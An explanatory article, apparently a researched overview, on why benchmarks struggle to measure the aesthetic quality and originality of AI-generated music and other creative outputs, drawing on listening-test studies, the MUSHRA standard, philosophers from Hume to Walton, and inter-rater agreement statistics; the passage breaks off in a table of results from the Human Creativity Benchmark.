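# Subjectivity in evaluating creative AI outputs: why aesthetic quality and originality resist standard benchmarks

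## What a benchmark requires, and what music generation lacks

Developers, researchers and users of generative AI want to know how good its text, images, video and music are, whether a new system improves on the last one, and whether the output is new or a rehash of the works the system learned from. In most of machine learning, researchers answer such questions with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method that lets them compare systems. Benchmarks work poorly for music, pictures and fiction. A song, for example, has no correct answer to be scored against, and competent listeners disagree about how good and how original it is.

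### The parts of a benchmark

Modern benchmarks go back to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA's Common Task Framework moved AI research away from grand claims about general intelligence and towards concrete learning problems, with public data for building models and separate, unseen data for testing them. The paper lists four components of a benchmark for predictive models: a statement of what to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) simplifies this to a contest in which model builders may use the training data however they like and models are ranked on the test data.

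For systems that make things, a benchmark's requirements can be grouped into four. Every system must face the same tasks. Each task needs a ground truth, the answer or label that the benchmark treats as correct. The benchmark also needs a metric, a rule or program that scores each output numerically against that ground truth. Finally, the conditions must be comparable, with the same number of attempts for every system, for example, and no human quietly picking out the best result.

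A useful benchmark score must also be reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result, and valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A stopwatch reliably measures a song's length, but length is not a valid measure of how good the song is. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, examines validity when the target is abstract, such as intelligence. If the task is only weakly linked to the target, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The review calls for better practice in establishing this link, so validity is a problem even in fields where answers are easy to check.

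The question "What is the smallest prime number above 90?" has a checkable answer. Every system can receive the same wording. The ground truth is 97, which anyone can confirm by hand. The metric is one point for 97 and zero for any other number, so two markers cannot disagree about the score. Comparable conditions might mean one attempt each and no calculator. Validity is harder to ensure because a model may have seen the question during training and remembered the answer, but the test's makers can change the number and ask again.

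A benchmark can allow many different good answers, but it needs a dependable way to recognise them. For example, if a coding task asks for a function that sorts a list of names, thousands of different programs would work. No one needs to choose a single correct one, because the scorer can run each program on hidden examples and check whether the names come out in order.

### A request for music, taken through the same steps

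Music generation systems differ in what they take as input and what they produce. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, describe systems that need no input and others that take a text prompt, a melody to harmonise or a phrase to continue. The output may be finished audio or symbolic music, meaning notes in a format such as MIDI that a performer or synthesiser still has to turn into sound. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, add lyrics, reference recordings and video to the inputs, and full songs, accompaniments and edits of existing recordings to the outputs. Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Music Arena*, point out that chatbots all turn text into text, whereas some music systems make only instrumentals and others produce vocals.

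It is already a little hard to give these systems the same task, such as the prompt "a melancholy bossa nova" (bossa nova is a soft Brazilian style that grew out of samba and jazz). Some systems accept free text and others require structured attributes, and Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues (2026) note in *TTM-Bench* that rewriting a prompt to suit each system may change the request. With care, a benchmark's makers can manage this problem.

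The first problem is the lack of a single ground truth, since countless melancholy bossa novas would be acceptable. If a benchmark used a famous recording as the answer, a system that produced a different and equally lovely piece would score badly. There is also no set of checks, like the hidden examples in the coding test, that would accept any good piece and reject the bad ones.

Researchers can check whether generated music matches parts of the request. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that is about as close to a conventional benchmark as music generation has come. The organisers built 100 prompts, each combining one genre, one instrument and one mood. An AI model that accepts sound then judges whether it can detect any trace of each concept in the clip, and the score is the share of concepts it detects. A clip made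 for the prompt "a melancholy bossa nova with guitar" would score two thirds if the model detected the bossa nova and the guitar but no melancholy.

This works tolerably well because the organisers chose their vocabulary to suit it. They kept a tag only if the judging model could find it in at least 85 per cent of the tracks that carried it. This rule and three other filters cut the number of tags from 595 to 143, which helps reliability but limits the test to concepts that a machine already recognises. The organisers also wrote 20 prompts with pairings absent from the training data, such as "heavy metal" with "calm", where a system might do something surprising. They left these prompts out of the automatic ranking because nobody had verified the metrics on such material.

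None of this measures whether the bossa nova is any good. Besides concept detection, the automatic ranking used Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones, and a score for how well the audio matched the prompt. To judge musical quality, the organisers had 35 volunteers rate clips by the six finalists from 1 to 5, and the listeners' order differed from the automatic one. The finalist they liked best, with an overall average of 3.34, had come fifth on the automatic scores, while one that had tied for second on those scores came fifth with listeners, averaging 2.97. The listeners' order is uncertain, because the top four averages lie within a quarter of a point of each other and individual ratings varied by more than a point. The disagreement is weak evidence against the metrics, but it is enough to show that they cannot replace listeners.

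The competition did establish comparable conditions. Every entrant had to train a model from scratch on the same Creative Commons collection of recordings, every clip lasted ten seconds, and the rules forbade hand-picking outputs. Shared tasks and fair conditions are therefore possible for music, but no ground truth for quality is available to check a metric against.

Adorni and colleagues get round the gap by borrowing a ground truth from existing music. They described 100 commercial tracks by attributes such as genre and tempo, asked 13 systems to meet each description, and scored the results with a weighted sum:

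score = 0.40 × semantic match + 0.35 × genre match + 0.25 × descriptor match

The semantic part measures how close the audio is to the prompt in an embedding space, where a neural network represents each clip or text as a list of numbers and similar items lie close together. The descriptor part covers tempo and whether the sound is warm, bright or harsh. A dull bossa nova with the right tempo and a warm sound could still score well. The paper presents the score as a measure of fit to the specification, not of overall performance, and leaves checking its weights against human judgement to later work.

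### Why language processing has common benchmarks

Natural language processing had an easier start because many of its tasks have checkable answers, such as which of four options is right or whether a review is favourable. Translations and summaries can be worded in several acceptable ways, so researchers share test sets with reference texts written by people, and metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an output has in common with them. These metrics are crude, but different laboratories can run the same test and compare the results.

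Some music tasks have the same advantage. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) notes that researchers use BLEU and ROUGE to evaluate systems that answer questions about a piece or caption it, and that one benchmark, MARBLE, covers 18 tasks such as finding the key, tempo or beat. Music generation lacks this advantage because the system must produce a new work instead of stating a fact about an existing one.

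Language also loses its advantage when a task has no single correct answer. If a chatbot is asked for a melancholy short story set in Rio, a reference text won't help evaluate the result, because a story that shared most of its words with the reference would be a copy, and one that shared hardly any might be excellent. Lerch and colleagues say that generative systems in general do not usually have a unique correct result. Music generation is much harder to benchmark than arithmetic or code, but probably not much harder than fiction.

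### What makes music awkward to score

Lerch and colleagues list five difficulties particular to music. Music unfolds in time and is highly structured. Its language is abstract, so it is unclear what the "content" of a piece is. The usual descriptors carry little musical meaning. The effect of a passage depends on what the listener has come to expect and how the music meets or upsets that expectation. Finally, performers keep reinterpreting musical ideas.

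Researchers often describe symbolic music by the number of different pitches in a piece or the share of notes that belong to its scale, but both descriptors are weak. A count of pitches does not account for the key, although the note C is the tonic in C major and sounds wrong in B major. The share of notes in the scale does account for the key, but a higher share does not mean better music. Bossa nova harmony uses many notes from outside the plain scale, so a piece with a perfect score might well be a poor imitation. Metrics for one style also do not carry over to another. The survey cites measures of groove and chord progression that seem apt for jazz but may miss what matters in other styles.

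Engineers test codecs, the programs that compress sound, under international standards that regulate the choice and training of listeners, the equipment, the room and the rating scale. Listeners compare the compressed versions with the original recording and rate how far each falls short. This works because the original is a ground truth, and a perfect codec would make no audible change to it. Generated music has no original to compare against. Even audio fidelity, meaning freedom from noise and distortion, becomes debatable, since a distorted guitar may suit the music.

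### Listening tests that do not match

Researchers have no dependable metric for quality, so they ask listeners, but they have no standard way to do it. In *An Empirical Study on How People Perceive AI-generated Music* (2022), Chu, Kim and colleagues reviewed the work behind 40 music generation models. Ten of the models had no listening test. The tests for the rest used 39 different rating criteria, many of them undefined. For example, nine papers used an "overall" rating without explaining it. The team sorted the criteria into 14 groups, dropped those that were rare or tied to a particular theme or emotion, and added creativity. This left eight criteria for all music (overall satisfaction, creativity, naturalness, melodiousness, richness, rhythmicity, correctness and structure) and a ninth, coherence, for systems that continue a given piece.

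The shorter list is an improvement, but its criteria still overlap. Listeners rate richness by how diverse and interesting a piece is, and creativity by whether it is "novel, valuable, and original", so someone who finds a piece interesting may well rate it higher on both. The creativity question also combines three qualities, so a novel but worthless piece has no obvious rating. For correctness, listeners rate whether the music plays with any technical glitch. Taken literally, a high rating would mean many glitches, the opposite of what the label suggests.

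Later tests did not settle on this list. *YuE* (2025), on an open model that generates whole songs, had listeners choose between pairs of clips. *Yin-Yang* (2025), on a system that develops short melodies into longer ones, used a five-point scale and a different set of questions with 22 people.

| Listening test | How listeners answer | Nearest thing to a question about musical quality |
|---|---|---|
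| Chu and colleagues | Seven-point scale, eight or nine criteria | How musical and harmonious is the piece? |
| *YuE* | Choice between two clips, ties discouraged | Artistic value and professionalism, measured against professional musicians |
| *Yin-Yang* | Five-point scale, seven criteria | How much do you like the music? |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Five-point scale, four criteria | Rhythmic stability, harmonic coherence, development and general listenability |

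Even when studies use the same term for a criterion, they may define it differently. Musicality, roughly the musical quality of a piece as listeners judge it, is among the most common criteria in listening tests. Kader and Karmaker found one paper that defined it as melodiousness and harmoniousness, and another that defined it as consistent melodic patterns and chords with a clear structural development. A repetitive loop with a pretty tune could meet the first definition but not the second.

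Studies also choose clips differently. Chu and colleagues generated ten pieces with each model and picked the three they found most satisfying to play to listeners, which the 2026 competition would have forbidden. Rescaling the scores cannot show whether a system with 5.3 out of 7 in one paper beats a system with 3.5 out of 5 in another, because the questions, clips and listeners all differ. Lerch and colleagues conclude that comparing studies is essentially impossible, and that talk of progress in the field is therefore questionable.

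They want agreed standards and argue that even imperfect ones would help. Their example is source separation, the task of splitting a recording into its instruments, where researchers have made progress while continuing to use a set of metrics with well-known faults. The comparison is a little generous to music generation, because source separation has a correct answer, the separate tracks before mixing, and the faulty metrics at least measure distance from it. Agreeing on questions for generated music would make results comparable between papers, which is useful, but it would not show that the questions measure quality.

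### The position in late 2026

Music generation does have benchmarks. Besides the competition and the comparison of 13 systems, there are now large shared collections of human judgements. Kader and Karmaker list MusicPrefs, with crowdsourced choices between pairs drawn from 183,000 clips; MusicEval, with more than 13,000 expert ratings of clips from 31 models; and SongEval, in which 16 professionals rated 2,399 songs. The public can vote between systems on Music Arena, and CMI-RewardBench tests reward models, which learn from human judgements to predict what people will prefer.

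Researchers still do not agree on how to evaluate generated music. MusicPrefs covers fidelity and musicality, MusicEval covers musical impression and fit to the prompt, and SongEval covers coherence, memorability, naturalness, clarity and musicality, so the shared datasets now differ in what they measure, as listening tests already did. In October 2026 Modrzejewski and colleagues proposed a minimum of nine items to report for a listening test, including how the researchers chose the prompts and clips, who the listeners were and how uncertain the result is. They also found that no standard protocol had emerged. Full songs with lyrics are the hardest to evaluate, because words, voice, arrangement and structure each need assessment, and no accepted measure distinguishes a coherent three-minute song from one that only sounds plausible from moment to moment.

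## Aesthetic quality as a kind of judgement

A listener who gives a generated bossa nova four out of five might mean that she enjoyed it, that it made her sad, that the recording sounded clean, that it matched the prompt, or that it is a good piece of music. Only the last is a judgement of aesthetic quality, meaning how good a work is as something to hear, see or read. Listening tests probably differ so much in their wording because researchers rarely decide which of these judgements they want.

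### Liking, emotion, fidelity and fit to the prompt

In ordinary cases, these judgements can differ for the same piece of music. Someone who dislikes bossa nova can still recognise a good example of it, and most people are fond of a few songs they would never defend as good. A plain tune can bring a listener to tears because her grandfather used to sing it. A studio can make a flawless recording of a dull piece. A clip can contain the rhythm, guitar and melancholy the user asked for and still be forgettable.

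Lerch and colleagues adopt a similar distinction from research on music and the mind. Affective responses change a listener's emotions or mood, hedonic responses are likes and dislikes, and aesthetic responses concern the attributes that make a work beautiful, elegant or coherent by the standards of its style. In practice, they note, researchers mostly measure aesthetic quality by asking listeners how much they like a piece or how interesting they find it. Asking only about "quality" is also unreliable, because an inexperienced listener may rate the recording instead of the composition. People given a score may judge how the composer handles repetition and variation, while those given a recording may also judge how expressive, or how human, the performance sounds.

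It is reasonable to ask listeners what they like, because people usually like music they think is good, and a piece that nobody ever enjoyed would have a weak claim to beauty. But if a listener says that she likes a song, she doesn't have to defend it, and a friend who hates the song has no reason to contradict her. If she says that it is a good song, they have something to argue about, though nothing obvious would settle the argument, as it might in a dispute about audio fidelity.

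### How engineers measure fidelity

The usual listening test for medium-quality audio is MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives the procedure in its standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

Suppose engineers want to compare eight codecs. They run a recording of about ten seconds through each one. They also make two deliberately poor versions, called anchors, by filtering out the sound above 3.5 kHz in one and above 7 kHz in the other. The 3.5 kHz anchor sounds roughly like an old telephone call. A listener gets the original, labelled as the reference, and eleven unlabelled versions: the eight from the codecs, the two anchors and a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference. She can switch between them, and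 she scores each unlabelled version from 0 to 100 on a scale with five bands, from bad to excellent.

The anchors keep the scale consistent because every listener hears the same two poor versions. The hidden reference helps identify careless listeners. It is identical to the original, so it should score at or near 100, and ITU tells organisers to exclude anyone who rates it below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the items. The same limit applies to listeners who rate the 7 kHz anchor above 90. If more than a quarter of the panel rates the anchor that highly for the same item, however, the filtering probably did little harm to that recording, and nobody is excluded because of it. Listeners must train beforehand on the full range of defects. Under tightly controlled conditions, 20 listeners are often enough.

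These listening tests depend on having the original recording. The ITU defines basic audio quality as "any and all detected differences" between the reference and the version under test, so listeners only have to compare sounds, without deciding whether the music is good. The ITU also wants excerpts whose artistic content is neither so attractive nor so wearisome that it distracts listeners from detecting defects.

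A generated clip has no original to serve as a reference. An organiser could still collect scores out of 100, and the ITU notes that people often misuse the name MUSHRA for tests without a reference and anchors. But if a listener gives a generated bossa nova 40 in such a test, the organiser can't tell whether she heard a defect, dislikes bossa nova or wasn't paying attention.

Deliberate distortion shows why audio quality is hard to judge without a reference. Rock guitarists overdrive their amplifiers to distort the sound. In a MUSHRA test, that distortion is part of the original, so a codec that removed it would score lower. Without an original, the same buzz could be a guitar tone or a fault in the model. Lerch and colleagues point out that engineers often assess speech without a reference, because everyone expects speech to be clear and intelligible, but that musicians' use of effects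 undermines any fixed list of defects.

The prompt sometimes helps a listener tell whether a sound is a defect. A user who asks for a lo-fi track, in a style that imitates worn tapes and records, wants the hiss and crackle. A prompt for "a melancholy bossa nova" helps less, because crackle might be a nod to old records or just noise. A few faults, such as a half-second gap in the middle of a sung word, would be hard to defend in almost any style. For other possible faults, a listener has to decide what kind of music she is hearing before she can call them defects, so even rating fidelity involves some aesthetic judgement.

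### Hume's critics

Philosophers have long argued about whether the arts have any equivalent of the reference recording. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that taste can be mistaken when works differ greatly in merit. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with Milton seemed to him as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. He found the opposing view, that nobody's taste can be mistaken because a feeling of beauty refers to nothing beyond itself, plausible only for works of roughly equal merit.

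Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Like the hidden reference in MUSHRA, the key shows who was judging accurately. Hume adds that the two men would have had the finer taste even if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to prove.

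Nobody can empty a poem or a song in this way. For Hume, the nearest equivalent is for a better critic to show a bad one that a principle of art he already accepts in other works also applies to the work in dispute. Such principles are general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. Writers can break them and still please, as Ariosto does despite his improbable plots and jumbled style.

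Hume therefore defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture), practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such judges are hard to identify, but he insists that who they are is a question of fact, and he expects mistakes to be corrected over time. His example is Homer, who was admired in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later.

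Hume's standard is hard to turn into a benchmark because it relies partly on whether a work outlasts fashion, and a clip that a model produced this morning hasn't had time to do so. Hume also accepts that good judges may disagree, without either being at fault, because of their temperament, age or national customs. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank those preferences. Hume's judges could therefore tell that Milton is better than Ogilby, but a benchmark mostly has to rank systems of similar quality, such as the leading finalists in the 2026 music competition.

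### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), separated the agreeable from the beautiful. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him, and it would be folly for someone who likes wind instruments to quarrel with someone who prefers strings. But someone who calls a concert beautiful talks as if beauty were a property of the concert, and demands that everyone agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* names the two conditions of such a judgement subjectivity and universality. The judgement rests on the judge's own pleasure, yet the judge claims that it holds for everybody.

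No proof can enforce that claim. Kant says that if he dislikes a play and its author cites famous critics and their rules, he will refuse to listen, and would sooner suppose that the rules are wrong than change his judgement. A hundred people praising a poem may make a reader doubt his own taste, but they cannot show him that the poem is beautiful, just as he cannot tell from a list of ingredients he likes whether he will like the dish. Kant describes a young poet who keeps his opinion of his poem despite the advice of his friends and the public. He changes his mind only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgement.

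If Kant is right, an average rating shows how much a group of people enjoyed a piece but cannot show that they were right to enjoy it. He says that the validity of a judgement of taste does not come from a "collection of votes". Surveys can still be useful, since Kant allows that other people's disagreement is a reason to suspect one's own judgement, and he observes that people often agree even about what is merely agreeable.

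Kant also separates beauty from emotion, probably too sharply for music. He holds that a pure judgement of taste does not depend on emotion or charm, and he counts the pleasant tone of an instrument as charm, so only the composition is a proper object of judgement. Listeners to electronic music have good reason to object, because much of its interest lies in the sound itself.

Kant's distinction between free and dependent beauty is more useful for music that people request by prompt. Dependent beauty presupposes an idea of what the thing should be, while free beauty does not. Kant classes all music without words as free beauty, along with flowers and wallpaper patterns. A church's beauty is dependent, so some decoration that would please the eye elsewhere is wrong for a church. An instrumental clip requested as a bossa nova seems closer to dependent beauty, even though it has no words.

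### Sibley on features, Walton on categories

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley explained in more detail why rules fail. Anyone with normal hearing and intelligence can learn that a fugue turns its theme upside down at a certain point, but hearing that a passage is delicate, balanced or trite takes taste. By taste, Sibley means an ability to notice such qualities, not a preference. These qualities depend on plain features, as a vase's delicacy depends on its particular colour and curve, but no list of plain features is enough to guarantee that something is delicate.

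Some non-aesthetic concepts have fixed conditions. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles must be a square. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of requirements, but skill at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough abilities of that sort establish that they are. The aesthetic term "delicate" does not work even in this looser way. A pale pink, slightly curving, lightly mottled vase may be delicate or merely insipid, because nearly the same features go with both qualities. Similarly, regular metre makes one poem strong and another monotonous.

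Sibley argues that a more precise vocabulary would not help, because the exact shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Similarly, a slow tempo, a soft guitar and a hushed voice could belong to a melancholy bossa nova or a limp one.

Sibley concedes that plain features can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting of one or two pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. He also allows for marginal cases, such as glassware, where thinner usually does mean more delicate. His argument concerns words like "delicate", not the overall verdict that a work is good. He says he would deny criteria for verdicts too, but he does not argue for it there, and Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, treats verdicts as a separate kind of judgement. A benchmark of aesthetic quality needs verdicts, so it has to bridge both the gap between plain features and aesthetic qualities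 and the gap between those qualities and how good the work is.

The American philosopher Kendall Walton offered a reason why the same feature can count for or against a work. In *Categories of Art* (1970), he imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. These all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces stand out from the wall like relief maps, some rolling and others jagged (quoted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020). In that society, Picasso's picture would count as a perfectly flat guernica. People who see it as a painting take the flatness for granted and notice the figures, while people who see it as a guernica do the reverse. Walton supposes that the picture, which seems violent and dynamic to us, would strike them as cold or lifeless.

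Walton calls a feature standard if works in a category normally have it, variable if it differs from work to work, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify a work from the category. The aesthetic qualities people find in a work depend on how they classify its features. Distortion is standard in punk and contra-standard in a lute song. Walton's own musical example is the piano, whose notes start to fade as soon as they sound. A piano melody can still seem sustained and singing because listeners hear it as piano music. *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton's later reply to commentators, describes aesthetic properties as both context dependent and perceptual. The category affects what people hear in the music, not just what they say about it afterwards.

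### The argument against a benchmark

These views suggest an argument that no benchmark of aesthetic quality is possible:

1. A benchmark needs a scoring rule.
2. A scoring rule for aesthetic quality must run from describable features of a work to how good the work is.
3. No such rule exists.
4. Therefore no benchmark of aesthetic quality is possible.

A benchmark needs a fixed way of scoring, but this can be a procedure rather than a formula. In the MUSHRA listening test, trained people score sound by following a procedure that other laboratories can repeat. A benchmark for music could likewise fix the prompts, the panel and the question, and average the answers.

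Scoring also probably doesn't have to rely on features anyone can describe. Engineers can train a neural network on songs that people have rated, and the network will then score a new song without anybody having stated a rule. The network is arguably a very long rule for turning the numbers in an audio file into a score, and Sibley's argument does apply to long and complicated rules. But Sibley denies only that a description can guarantee an aesthetic quality, and a benchmark can do without a guarantee if its scores are right often enough to rank systems.

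Sibley describes a human version of such a network, a man without taste who works out rules by shrewd observation and often correctly says which objects are delicate. According to Sibley, the man is guessing, and a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations without warning. For a benchmark, it hardly matters whether the scorer really appreciates delicacy, but this fragility matters a lot. Developers who compete on a score will push their systems towards whatever raises it, which is likely to produce the odd cases that a guesser gets wrong.

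The premise that no rule exists is the strongest. Sibley supports it with persuasive examples rather than a proof, and it would be very hard to name a single feature that always makes music better. A benchmark could still catch some failures by rule, since a clip that holds one soft chord for three minutes cannot be frenetic. Hume's general observations about what pleases people could also hold as tendencies, but neither would be enough to judge how good a piece is.

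The conclusion is therefore too strong, but the argument does show that features of the music cannot justify a benchmark's scores. The benchmark's authority has to come from the people whose judgements it collects or imitates, and Hume's critics are the obvious candidates. SongEval, which uses professional raters, already comes fairly close to what Hume proposed.

### Choosing the critics and the category

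Someone still has to choose the critics. Organisers of a MUSHRA test can check whether a listener scores the same clip the same way twice and whether she hears differences that are known to be there. A music panel could use the first check, but it would only show consistency, which people with narrow tastes can also have. Of Hume's requirements, practice and comparison are the easiest to check, by asking critics what they have heard and for how long. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are much harder to check, and delicacy can't be checked against a known answer, as it was for Hume's wine tasters when the key was found in the cask.

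An organiser who chooses judges by their credentials, or by their agreement with critics already on the panel, will also reproduce whatever that group overlooks. Hume's essay illustrates the risk. He assumed that "a peasant or Indian" would admire the coarsest painting, and his examples of lasting greatness are Greek, Roman and European. Similarly, a panel of pop producers might hear a samba singer's loose timing as a mistake. Measuring how closely panellists agree cannot show whether they were the right people to ask.

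Even excellent critics' labels depend on the category in which they judge a work. The critics in Walton's imaginary society could be as expert as any in ours, and a model that learned from them would give Picasso's picture low marks for vitality. Likewise, a model that learned from ratings of polished pop might well penalise punk for hiss, distortion and unsteady tempo. Using separate panels and models for each style would reduce the problem, and organisers could choose among them when a prompt names a style.

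AI outputs may not belong to artistic categories in the ordinary way. On Walton's theory, a work's correct category depends partly on its extrinsic properties, meaning facts beyond how it looks, such as what the maker intended and which categories the maker's society recognised. In a 2025 paper, Savcic, a philosopher at the University of Rijeka, argues that images by AICAN, the generator in a 2017 study by Ahmed Elgammal, lack the extrinsic properties needed to categorise them correctly. She concludes that critics cannot evaluate these images as they evaluate human artworks.

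The objection is strong for an image that a model produces without a specific request. It is weaker for a bossa nova that a user requested and then picked from several attempts, because the user had a well-established category in mind. Requests that cross styles, such as the calm heavy metal in the 2026 competition, are harder cases. Few critics have had much practice with calm heavy metal, and anyone scoring it must first decide whether to hear it as weak metal or as something else.

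## Disagreement among judges: error or taste

Even carefully chosen critics will disagree about some of the music. Averaging their scores makes sense if the disagreements are errors, because errors tend to cancel out across enough critics. If the disagreements are differences of taste, the average may describe nobody's opinion. To tell error from taste, researchers first need to measure how much the critics disagree.

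### How to measure agreement

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. Suppose three listeners rank four songs, giving 1 to the best:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Listener 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Listener 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

If the listeners agreed perfectly, the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. If their rankings cancelled out completely, every total would be 7.5. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

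W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In this formula, m is the number of judges, n is the number of songs, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their mean. For these listeners, S = 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37, so W = 444/540 = 0.82. W is high because all three ranked A and B above C and D, and differed only on the order within each pair.

Suppose that two listeners like quiet songs and rank four songs 1, 2, 3, 4, while two others like loud songs and rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. Every song's ranks add up to 10, so Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings, is 0. An organiser who saw only that figure might conclude that no two listeners agreed, although each agrees perfectly with one other.

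W can also overstate agreement in a small panel. Judges who rank at random get an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of judges. For a panel of five that is 0.2, so a W of 0.3 is not much better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works for ratings as well as rankings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings, the observed disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same item. The expected disagreement is the same average over all pairs of scores in the set, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative alpha means judges disagree more than chance would predict. Treating the ranks above as ratings gives an alpha of 0.76 for the three listeners and −0.25 for the two camps.

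Alpha can be low even when judges give similar scores, because it also depends on how much the items differ. If one judge gives four good clips 4, 5, 4 and 5 and another gives them 5, 4, 4 and 5, their scores are never more than a point apart, but their alpha is only 0.13.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between judges or random noise. Some versions count a judge's general strictness as disagreement and others ignore it. Researchers can report the ICC for a single judge or for the average of the whole panel, and the second figure is always higher if the judges agree at all. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

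reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of one judge.

### Reliable averages from judges who disagree

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared teams of AI models with teams of people on their ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste. Five trained judges rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness. Their average ratings had respectable reliability, at 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, a single judge's reliability would be only about 0.49 and 0.38, respectively.

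The judges followed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In the standard procedure, people who know the field rate a set of works in random order, relative to each other and by their own sense of creativity. The researcher then checks how well the raters agree.

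The technique gives researchers a substitute for ground truth, and it resembles Hume's joint verdict of good critics. Its weakness is that it uses agreement both to test reliability and to define creativity. A song that half the experts think brilliant and half think worthless gets a middling score, though it may well be more creative than one they all find fairly inventive.

Hu and colleagues also changed the procedure in ways that probably raised agreement. Their judges practised on 80 ideas for each problem and met to agree on what the points of the scale meant. An AI model had already rewritten every idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words, so that the judges would not react to the wording. This rewriting is sensible for ideas about plastic waste, but it would remove much of what judges are supposed to assess in a song or a story.

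The gap between panels and single judges also appears in studies of singing and pictures. In *Toward a cognitive framework of expert singing-voice evaluation in bel canto pedagogy*, four evaluators scored 20 participants on a scale from 0 to 2. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of pictures from a standard set, and the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and compared the averages.

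| Study | What people judged | Reliability of the average | Agreement between single judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Novelty of ideas | 0.83 (five judges) | about 0.49 |
| Hu and colleagues | Usefulness of ideas | 0.75 (five judges) | about 0.38 |
| *Toward a cognitive framework of expert singing-voice evaluation in bel canto pedagogy* | Singing voice | 0.73 (four judges) | 0.40 |
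| *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* | Beauty of pictures | 0.98 (half the sample) | 0.40 |

With enough listeners, almost any average score can be reliable. If a single listener's scores had a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 100 listeners' scores would have a reliability of 0.92. Another hundred listeners of the same kind would then probably give the songs similar average scores, even though any two individual listeners might disagree.

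Individual listeners can agree very little about generated music. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated how salty, sweet, bitter and sour AI-generated songs sounded. Alpha was between 0.10 and 0.19 in each country, and two listeners typically differed by just over a point on a five-point scale. Low agreement is not very surprising for such an odd question, but the paper warns that a group's averages could form a clear pattern even if its members disagreed completely.

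### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Most benchmarks average out disagreement among judges, but Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) try to preserve it in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. They argue that professionals often disagree because their tastes differ, and that an evaluation should separate convergence, where judges apply shared standards, from divergence, where several judgements can be valid at once. In their view, developers should make models dependable where professionals converge and easy to steer where professionals diverge.

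The evaluators were 28 professionals from 13 countries, recruited through Contra, a company that connects creative workers with teams that train AI models. They assessed landing pages (the first page a website visitor sees), desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The prompts followed three stages of a typical job: ideation, when designers look for a promising direction; mockup, when they develop it; and refinement, when they make small corrections to nearly finished work.

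Four AI models answered each prompt, and about five evaluators worked in each area without knowing which model had made which output. They compared the outputs in all six pairings and chose the one they preferred in each. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal, and explained their judgements in writing. The paper reports 5,940 choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses from 93 prompts.

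Agreement between the evaluators, measured by Kendall's W, changed from stage to stage, and in different directions:

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

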